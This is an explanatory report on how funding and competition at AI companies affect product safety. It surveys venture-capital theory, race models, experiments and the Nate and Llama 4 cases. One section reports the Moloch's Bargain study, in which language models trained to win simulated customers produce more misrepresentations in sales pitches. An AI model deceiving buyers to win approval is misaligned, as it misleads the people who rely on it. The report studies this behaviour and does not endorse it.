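# How business incentives at AI companies affect product safety and accountability to customers

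## How AI companies are funded and why it matters to customers

Many companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products rely for years on money from investors. Critics argue that this dependence rewards companies for growing fast and impressing investors and the press, which harms customers and makes products less safe. Defenders of the industry reply that customers abandon products that fail them, so companies seeking profit have good reason to make their products safe. The dispute covers chatbots, robotaxis and consumer gadgets, and much of it concerns financial and legal arrangements that long predate AI.

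Venture capital funds invest money in young companies in exchange for shares, expecting a few large successes to cover the losses from many failures. Fund managers raise this money from pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions. They get it back, ideally several times over, when a bigger company buys the startup or when the startup holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange.

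Before an IPO, a company has no daily market price. Its valuation is the price per share that the latest investors paid, multiplied by the total number of shares. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price, $11 billion buys less than one percent of the company, so a few investors' expectations determine the value assigned to everyone else's shares, and those expectations can change. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI had aimed in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and it postponed its IPO.

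Three legal ideas matter for customers. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts or damages beyond that. An externality is a harm that a company's activity causes to people outside its transactions, such as a woman whose face a stranger pastes into a fake nude image with an AI tool. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, are both public benefit corporations, but that status does not in itself give a harmed customer a claim for compensation.

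### Why a fund may prefer the riskier plan

*Risk-Seeking Governance*, by the American law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023), gives the fullest account of how investors' money might affect a company's conduct. Broughman and Wansley think venture capitalists want startups to take more risk and have to persuade the founders to agree. Legal scholars had long described venture capitalists as monitors who sit on a startup's board and stop its founders from slacking or wasting money, a description that Broughman and Wansley think is wrong about who wants more risk.

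The reason is power-law returns, in which a handful of investments produce most of a fund's profit. Broughman and Wansley cite data from one large institution that invested in many venture funds: about 6% of the funds' investments produced about 60% of the returns. The most successful funds had more losing investments than the others, and their best single investment returned about seventy times the stake. If a fund puts equal sums into twenty startups, nineteen fail and the last returns sixty times the stake, the fund has tripled its money. Fund managers' pay also encourages risky bets, since they typically keep 20% of the profits and bear no share of the losses.

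Suppose, using made-up figures, that a startup can choose between two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of producing a company worth $100 million and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value, meaning the average result over many tries, is $90 million. The aggressive plan has only a 6% chance of success, but would produce a company worth $2 billion, so its expected value is $120 million. A fund with fifty such companies would on average see 45 cautious successes, worth $4.5 billion in total, or three aggressive ones, worth $6 billion, so it prefers the aggressive plan. There is about a one in twenty chance that all fifty aggressive bets fail (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045), but the institutions that invest in the fund spread their money over many other investments and can absorb the loss.

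The founder has only one company, and the aggressive plan has a 94% chance of leaving the founder with nothing. Broughman and Wansley model a founder's dislike of risk by assuming that satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, so four times the money is only twice as satisfying. By that measure, the cautious plan in the example is worth as much to the founder as a guaranteed $81 million. The aggressive plan is worth only about $7 million, so few founders would choose it unprompted.

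Investors get their way partly through the kind of shares they buy. Venture funds usually take preferred stock, which pays back their investment before the founders receive anything. Broughman and Wansley give the example of a startup that raises $20 million and has four equally likely outcomes under each of two strategies. With a low-risk strategy, it sells for $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, an average of $33 million. With a high-risk strategy, it sells for nothing in two of the four cases and for $50 million or $150 million in the others, an average of $50 million.

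If the investors hold ordinary shares, the risk-averse founder narrowly prefers the low-risk strategy. If they instead hold a type of preferred stock that takes the first $20 million of any sale and a share of the rest, a sale at $12 million or $20 million pays the founder nothing, the same as bankruptcy, and a sale at $25 million leaves only $5 million to divide. The low-risk strategy then loses most of its appeal, and the founder switches to the high-risk strategy without being told to.

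Investors also provide money in stages, usually enough for twelve to twenty-four months, with agreed milestones for each stage. A founder who misses them may be unable to raise money for the next stage. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors offer founders an unwritten bargain in return for taking this risk. Founders get a chance to sell some of their shares early, good odds of keeping their jobs after a setback, and help finding a soft landing if the company fails. This bargain loosens supervision while raising the stakes. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startup boards that investors controlled after the first major funding round fell from 37.3% to 10.1%.

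Outsiders do not hear what investors tell founders in private, so it is harder to say how much of this happens in practice. Broughman and Wansley rely on public advice and on patterns of behaviour. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture capitalist, recommends "blitzscaling", which includes launching products that embarrass their makers and letting "fires burn", meaning neglecting long-term risks until they threaten the company's survival. Broughman and Wansley also cite Zenefits, an insurance startup whose chief executive recalled planning to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014. An investor on the board replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits also let people without licences sell insurance, until regulators in Washington state, where that is a felony, opened an investigation. It is plausible that the investor's pressure to hire led to the unlicensed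 selling, but Broughman and Wansley do not demonstrate it.

They list other explanations for the decline in supervision. Funds compete harder for promising startups and may offer easy terms to win them. Cloud computing has made software companies cheap to start, which encourages funds to make many small investments and monitor each one less. Startups stay private for longer and accumulate investors who disagree.

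This theory also does not directly address product safety, because "risk" in the model means that financial results vary widely. Staking everything on an expensive, untested idea need not endanger anyone, and financial stability does not guarantee that a company's products are safe. Financial risk-taking can endanger people when the quickest way to grow is to skip tests, launch early or ignore a law. Finding out whether a particular AI company faced that choice requires evidence about that company, not just a general theory of startups.

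### Persuading investors before users

A second criticism concerns whom a company has to please. In *AI Has an Uber Problem*, Tim O'Reilly (2024), the founder of a technology publishing company, compares AI with ride-hailing and argues that founders now compete for funding before they compete for customers. In his account, the company with the richest backers wins because it can sell below cost until its rivals give up. The market judges a company late, at its IPO or afterwards, and companies delay their IPOs because a small number of wealthy investors will supply all the capital they need. Meanwhile, founders and employees can sell some of their shares privately before the public has seen the accounts.

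Uber and Lyft are O'Reilly's main example. They used billions of dollars of venture capital to subsidise rides and drove out other firms, including Sidecar, which had pioneered using GPS to match drivers with passengers but could not raise enough money to keep up. By O'Reilly's account, Uber and Lyft became profitable only after raising prices steeply. Because rides had been cheap for years, passengers' use of the service was little evidence of whether they would choose it at a price that covered its costs.

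O'Reilly writes more about monopoly and wasted experiments than about safety, and does not discuss reporters, but the argument extends fairly easily to both. News coverage and good demonstrations both reach investors. Unlike a product, which has to work every day for strangers, a demonstration has to work only once, for a chosen audience. A company that must raise money again in a year or so may reasonably decide that the demonstration is more urgent. Customers would then be the first to discover, after paying, that the product is less reliable than the demonstration suggested.

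The Uber comparison has limits. O'Reilly accepts that some companies need a great deal of capital for real costs, and praises Tesla and SpaceX for spending theirs on research, factories, batteries and rockets. Training large AI models is also expensive, as O'Reilly grants, so heavy fundraising alone does not show that a company is neglecting its users. O'Reilly also has a commercial interest in the matter, since O'Reilly's publishing company sells AI services built on its own content and favours smaller, specialised models.

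The essay's claim that investors in AI expect their money back "a hundredfold" may describe people who backed a laboratory in its first years, but it fits later investors less well. For someone who buys into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a hundredfold return would require the company to be worth $125 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have also provided much of the money behind the largest laboratories, partly as credit for computing services, and they want customers for their data centres as well as a rising share price. The power-law argument therefore applies best to startups and their early backers. At the largest AI companies, investors may press for speed for different reasons, such as protecting a valuation before an IPO.

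### When other people bear the cost

So far, the example of the two plans has included only shareholders' gains. Suppose the aggressive plan also causes users $50 million in expected harm, and nobody compensates them.

| | Cautious plan | Aggressive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 6% |
| Value of the company if it succeeds | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Expected value to shareholders | $90 million | $120 million |
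| Expected uncompensated harm to users | none | $50 million |
| Expected value to society | $90 million | $70 million |

The fund still prefers the aggressive plan, because the $50 million does not appear in its accounts. Society would do better with the cautious one. The two rankings part company as soon as the expected harm exceeds $30 million, the difference between the two plans' value to shareholders. (The sum is a simplification: it leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay, and whatever rival companies lose.)

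Making the company pay for the harm would cut its expected value under the aggressive plan to $70 million, and the fund would then choose caution out of self-interest, but only if the company had the money to pay. A company worth $2 billion can pay if the harm comes with success. If the harm comes with failure instead, each of the 94 failures in every hundred leaves about $53 million of damage and a company with no money, while limited liability protects the shareholders from the claims. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Broughman and Wansley conclude that some of the risk in venture-funded companies falls on outsiders in this way, and that other risks materialise only after the investors have sold their shares.

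Users might also protect themselves by refusing to buy a dangerous product, but only if they know about the danger. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a paper on competition among AI developers, distinguishes two problems. If buyers cannot find out how likely a product is to fail, or how badly, the company has too little reason to invest in safety. If the failure injures people who never bought the product, even a perfectly informed buyer may not care enough. Only the injury to non-buyers is strictly an externality. Better information would help buyers, but protecting non-buyers requires something else, such as liability law or regulation.

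The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, applies this reasoning to general-purpose AI in its discussion of market failures. Private companies have weaker incentives to prevent harm when it is spread thinly over many people, appears late or is hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI have at least one of these features. A company that spends time on additional tests can also lose market share if a less careful rival releases first. The law may not correct these incentives, because a victim has to connect an injury to a particular design choice while much of the relevant information stays inside the company. Responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed it or the person who used it.

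The evidence that these incentives reduce safety spending at AI companies is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that theory and studies of other industries suggest firms underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets where development is expensive, each additional sale costs little and a product gains value as more people use it. General-purpose AI fits that description, so it is reasonable to infer that AI companies underinvest too, but direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking at the time.

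The problem also has less to do with venture capital than critics sometimes suppose. A company funded entirely by sales would still be tempted to ignore harm to outsiders and would still fear a faster rival. Investors could strengthen that temptation, but the market-failure explanation holds without them.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate policies, public statements, journalism and academic work. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its ethics reviewers and published principles, but the reviewers have little power over decisions. Frimpong sorted the documents under five headings: the formal ethics structures, their authority over decisions, the competitive pressure on the company, employees' ability to raise concerns, and the result. All four companies had visible structures for responsible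 AI, but Frimpong concludes that these structures had limited authority when the pressure to release products grew.

Frimpong's account is useful as a description, mainly because it directs attention to whether a safety team can delay a launch, which a published policy does not reveal. It is weak evidence of cause, and Frimpong does not offer it as a test of cause. One researcher did all the coding, without interviews or internal records. Frimpong selected companies that had faced both strong competition and public controversy over AI governance. The sample includes no companies under less pressure, so it cannot show whether they have fewer controversies. Frimpong also found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft but still counted the company as an illustration of the risk.

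The study also concerns competition rather than investor pressure. Google, Meta and Microsoft have long been publicly traded and earn large profits. If their ethics teams lost influence as OpenAI's did, dependence on venture capital cannot be the whole explanation and may not be the main one.

### The case that profit supports safety

Others agree with the critics that companies follow their incentives, but argue that those incentives encourage safety. A bank or hospital that buys an AI system wants it to give correct answers, keep data private and behave predictably. If the system fails, the buyer must answer to its own angry customers and perhaps a regulator. It will therefore pay more for a supplier it trusts, or switch if it loses that trust. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 acknowledges that releasing a system without adequate safeguards can damage users' trust and the company's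 reputation, and that this loss may outweigh the advantage of speed in the long run.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the argument mathematically. In the model, one AI company supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies suffer the damage to their reputation, and the supplier is not liable. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates its fee, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes with the others for customers.

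An agency's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the extra cost from imperfect training, and *β* determines how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. More safety training lowers the agencies' costs, with diminishing returns. The supplier benefits because an agency that saves money on accidents can afford a higher fee, so even a supplier with no legal responsibility and no interest in ethics has a reason to spend on safety.

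Competition helps in one respect, because each agency wants lower costs than its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. The supplier, however, captures only part of what its customers save. If it can bargain for half of the savings, it will stop investing when one more dollar of safety training would save the agencies two dollars, although everyone together would gain if it continued. Tsoy finds that the supplier may therefore invest too little even to maximise the industry's own profits.

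The model also excludes catastrophes and covers only ordinary errors that more training can reduce. Its main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model assumes that access to AI does not let one firm drive the others from the market. Most importantly for customers, it concerns business buyers who notice accidents and bear the losses. Someone who uses a free chatbot at home has no negotiated contract, may not recognise bad advice, and brings in money in ways other than paying for reliability.

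Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup school and investor Y Combinator, makes a more practical version of the case in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He points to aviation, where decades of safety work have made billions of passengers a year comfortable boarding aircraft, and to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that makes online business possible by making it trustworthy. Ralston now runs a venture fund that directly finances companies selling AI safety tools, including one that develops insurance standards for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. He therefore has a stake in the thesis, and the aviation example is limited support for it because airlines and aircraft makers also work under government certification and compulsory accident investigation. Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest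 dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control.

Funding also affects how much safety work a company can do. Testers, security engineers and computing time are expensive, and a company with healthy revenue can afford more of them than a charity can. Grants can also end suddenly. The FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects within about six months in 2022, then ended when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed. Profit can also relieve pressure on a company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for advanced AI, suggests that owners and managers of AI startups probably worry about survival as well as winning the market, despite their high valuations, and that this makes them care even less about extreme risks. If that is right, a profitable company has one less reason to hurry. Patient investors could have the same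 effect by paying for another six months of tests.

These arguments show that profit and safety often go together. This happens when the buyer can recognise a fault, the buyer or the company suffers from it, and the company expects to be around long enough for its reputation to matter. But the arguments don't guarantee that a company with money for safety will spend it that way. Frimpong's three profitable giants could all afford strong ethics teams, but that didn't mean those teams could stop a launch.

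### Three claims to test

Critics of investor-funded companies make three claims about what investor pressure causes, though they tend to present them as a single charge. Any one of the claims could be true while the others are false.

Investor pressure may lead a company to launch or expand before it has dealt with known risks, because a funding round, a valuation or an IPO depends on doing so. Good evidence of this would be a particular decision that changed after investors, or executives worried about investors, asked for speed. A fast launch is not enough evidence, because fear of a rival, a founder's ambition or an honest mistake about the product can also cause one.

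Another claim is that investor pressure causes showmanship. The sign of this is a gap between what a company showed investors and reporters and what its product did for customers at the time. Because all companies advertise, and many founders sincerely expect next year's product to match this year's promise, the claim is stronger where people inside the company knew about the gap and the showmanship helped bring in money.

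The last claim is that investor pressure weakens customer accountability, a company's duty to tell customers about faults, correct them and compensate those harmed. How carefully a company releases a product does not determine how it treats customers after something goes wrong, and even a slow and careful company may conceal a defect for months. This claim also has the weakest outside evidence, because customers cannot tell whether a company hid a fault to protect its next funding round or on its lawyers' advice. Usually only internal documents or sworn testimony can show which.

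## Economic models and experiments on competition and safety

Outsiders rarely see an AI company decide whether to postpone a launch, so economists and computer scientists have studied such decisions through mathematical models and through experiments in which people or AI systems act as companies. Because none of the models and experiments below includes an investor, they mainly help to separate the effects of rivalry from those of funding.

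### A two-company game

Suppose two companies with competing chatbots must each decide whether to finish testing before release. The table gives made-up profits in millions of dollars.

| | Company B tests | Company B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| Company A skips testing | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If company B tests, company A earns 13 by skipping and 10 by testing. If B skips, A earns 8 by skipping and 6 by testing. A earns more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger.

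If skipping tests costs a company 4, through a fine, a damages claim or lost customers, a company that skips earns 9 when its rival tests and 4 when its rival skips. Testing still earns 10 and 6, so it is now the better choice in both cases. A 10% chance of losing 40 has the same effect on a company that cares only about average profit. A cost below 2 changes nothing, and a cost between 2 and 3 leads one company to test while the other skips. Only a cost above 3 makes testing the better choice for each company regardless of what the other does.

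Companies also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to test for as long as the other does, and to stop testing forever once the other skips. A company that breaks the promise gains an extra 3 once and loses 2 in every later round, so neither gains by breaking it if the chance of another round is always at least 60%. The arrangement also requires each company to know whether the other tested, which is hard to tell from outside.

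### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

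A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Power-law returns may raise enmity, since a fund that depends on one huge success gains little from owning the company that comes second.

In the first case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n* with *n* teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, they stay at full safety.

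If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins and only has to deter the runner-up. With a lead of *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. For example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 give a safety level of 0.5. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. It does not try, because losing is worth (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2.

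Putting *μ* = 1 into the formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. More information does too, because a leader who knows that a rival is close has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. However, extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than risk-taking does. Only weak teams take large risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

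Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this model to study a way to make losing less bad for companies. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed in 2020, companies promise in advance to give a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI to good causes. The losers receive no money directly, but part of the winner's profits goes to something they value instead of to a competitor. Companies therefore have less reason to take risks to win.

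The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), where *τ* is the pledged share of profits and *d* is how much the companies dislike the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). In the example with a lead of 0.3, pledging half the profits with *d* = 0.4 lowers enmity from 0.6 to 0.375. The leader's safety level then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 20%. The expected value of the race to the leader also rises, from 0.5 to 0.64, because it is much more likely to have any profits to share. A pledge of 62.5% would eliminate the risk.

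Companies have the most to gain from the clause when the race is most dangerous. But a company that refuses to sign still benefits if the others become more careful, so Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has joined. They acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt attempts to enforce the contract in court.

The bigger limitation for customers is that companies in this model care about safety because they would lose everything in a disaster. A chatbot that gives harmful advice to a few thousand people usually does not destroy its maker, and the windfall clause does little about that kind of harm.

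### How much of the haste comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why leading AI companies might move too fast. One is competition, since a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of leading the market. The other is an externality. A catastrophe would destroy the future profits of every company in the race, but each company counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

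Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies each put half their computing power into making AI more capable and get through this period in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months. Gan assumes that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the common rule, the chance is 6%.

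Gan then removes the two causes one at a time. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the damage has less reason to limit the risks it takes to win the prize.

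| Share of the gap due to the contest | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

These percentages come from a calibration that Gan describes as illustrative, not from measurements of real companies. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set the value of arriving early high enough to make them do so. The model therefore attributes to the contest any haste that its other causes can't explain. The calibration also fails under some other assumptions. For example, if the period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no value of arriving early makes a 50% research share a stable outcome.

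Still, the model is useful for considering how investors might affect the risk. In Gan's main case, the winner's prize is half of the industry's eventual value. If the prize is a quarter of that value and its sensitivity to speed stays the same, companies put only 8% of their computing power into research and the risk falls to 49%. If it is three quarters, they put in as much as the model allows and the risk rises to 81%. Investors who reward only the leader could have an effect similar to that of a larger prize, though Gan does not model them. A company funded by its own profits would also want to win.

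The model also suggests that one careful company can do little alone. When one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised four layers of safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed, so Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race. It could still make the race safer. If every company raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would respond by raising their research share to 75%, which would cancel part of the benefit.

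### How people behave in a race

These models assume that companies calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people do in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. 340 people finished, and the main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

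The winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Losers kept their points.

Players in the 90% group had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe earn 68 each but have only a 10% chance of keeping them, so they average 6.8. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing it, and averages about 99 points.

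Participants chose Unsafe about 58% of the time overall, with 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10% and 56% in each of the groups with maximums of 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, and that people's general attitude to gambling would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

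The clearest of the other patterns was imitation. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that companies will be careful only while their rivals are, and that one company's shortcut can spread.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. But this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler version that estimated a single effect of race position for everyone, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices, if anything. I would not base policy on the effect of falling behind until someone has repeated the experiment with that prediction made in advance.

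Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often people would choose Unsafe without one. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a company whose product injures users bears only part of the harm, which could make it less careful than the participants were. But companies also have safety staff, reputations to protect and far more than £2 at stake, which could make them more careful.

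Researchers can run such games more cheaply with AI systems as players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play the same race. The models responded differently to their rivals' choices and to being ahead or behind. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate the payoffs, and presenting the same game differently could change later choices. Simulated players are therefore a poor substitute for people unless researchers have checked their behavior against that of people.

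### When business customers pay for faults

In a race for a single prize, a careless company loses nothing until a disaster happens, but ordinary faults can cost it money sooner because customers notice them. Tsoy models this cost for travel agencies and their AI provider. Tsoy solves the model backwards, from the agencies' final competition for customers to the provider's first decision about safety training, so each company anticipates how its choice will affect later ones.

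In Tsoy's formula, an agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, where *n* is the number of units of safety data. If *a* is $2, *b* is $1 and *β* is 0.5, a sale costs the agency $3 with one unit, $2.50 with four, $2.25 with sixteen and $2.10 with a hundred, so each further unit saves less. An agency's own data counts more than the provider's because it fits the agency's work better.

The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower costs takes some sales from its competitors. These sales are a gain for the agency but mostly a transfer within the industry. With five agencies selling fairly similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* = 0.5, the formulas give about 2.4 times as much safety data as would maximize total profit. With two agencies, they give about 1.4 times as much.

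Agencies can spend more than the industry would like and still spend too little to protect the public. More competition can even reduce total spending, because when many agencies share a market, each sells less and so saves less from a lower cost per sale.

The provider may still spend too little on training because it keeps only part of what that training saves the agencies. The agencies would together pay for more, but each negotiates separately and benefits from the provider's training no matter who funds it. As long as the agencies add their own training, they make up for the shortfall, and the main loss is wasted effort, because five agencies each do work that the provider could have done once. The shortfall affects the finished product when agencies rely entirely on the provider.

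Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard, for either the provider's model or the finished product, never reduces total safety investment in the model, but a very strict one could make agencies give up AI or drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents raise *b* and so make safety training more worthwhile, much like the charge of 4 in the two-company game. These results assume perfect enforcement and agencies with identical costs, and, like the rest of Tsoy's analysis, they leave out catastrophes.

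### When customers cannot check

Shoppers usually cannot check a product description before buying. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train AI to win over such an audience. It used two small language models, Llama and Qwen, which anyone can download and modify. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, with instructions to stay truthful.

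Twenty invented customers, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then compared two pitches for the same product, explained their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou retrained one version of each model on the pitches that most customers preferred, and another on those pitches together with the customers' comments. Afterwards a larger model, GPT-4o, compared new pitches with the original descriptions and flagged misrepresentations. For instance, one retrained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" although the description did not mention silicone.

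El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Training Llama on the preferred pitches alone raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%. Training it on both the pitches and the customers' comments raised sales by 5.9% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The study involved no actual purchases. A 6.3% increase in sales means that the retrained model won about 56.3% of its contests against the original, compared with 50% for an even match.

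The 14.0% is also a relative increase from a low base. Misrepresentation rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times and averaged the results. The original and retrained models had the same rate, 2.54%, in two of the runs, so the difference comes from the third, mostly because the original model's rate was unusually low in that run.

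Other results in the paper are stronger. When El and Zou described the simulated customers by age, sex, education, income and where they lived instead of by life story, the same training raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation from 2.4% to 3.6%, with an increase in all three runs. When they trained the models to write social media posts that attract engagement, Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

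The link between deception and success is less consistent. With the original audience, training made Qwen's pitches more misleading but raised its sales by about half a percentage point at most.

The simulated customers also limit the experiment because GPT-4o mini may prefer text that resembles its own, so a model could win by imitating its style. El and Zou partly checked this by showing people pairs of product descriptions. People preferred the retrained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to human readers. The comparison did not test whether false claims caused that gain.

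The simulated customers also never received the product. A real buyer can discover that the case is not silicone, return it and leave a bad review, and enough bad reviews might make honesty the better strategy. The experiment covers only the time before customers find out, but that may be long enough for dishonesty to benefit a company that must raise money again within a year or so.

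## Nate and Llama 4 as products shown to investors and the press

The shopping app Nate and Llama 4, a group of AI models Meta released in April 2025, looked better to outsiders than they were in ordinary use. US authorities accuse Nate's founder of defrauding investors. Meta advertised Llama 4 using a high score from a version it labelled "experimental", but the version people could download did much worse.

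### The people behind Nate's "buy" button

Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in 2018. A user who found sneakers on a shop's website could press "buy" in the app, and Nate would pick the size, fill in the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that AI did this work. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Saniger, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account below rests on the authorities' allegations.

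According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), when Nate first raised money from venture capital funds, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were placing virtually all of its orders by hand. In February 2020 an employee of one fund asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. He attached conditions, such as excluding declined credit cards and out-of-stock items, but the SEC says his answer still implied that most purchases needed no human help. Within five weeks that fund and another had each invested $4 million.

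Nate opened the app to the public in July 2020 and raised about $34 million more in the first half of 2021. In its presentation to investors, Nate described neural networks (a kind of AI that learns from examples) that could read web pages and shop as people do. On June 11, 2021, an employee who worked on automation confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The funding round closed that month, and Saniger sold $3 million of his shares to one of the investors.

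Before the investment, the employee who had asked about human involvement tested the app by buying something, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later. An investor who tried the app without Saniger present could therefore still get better service than an ordinary customer.

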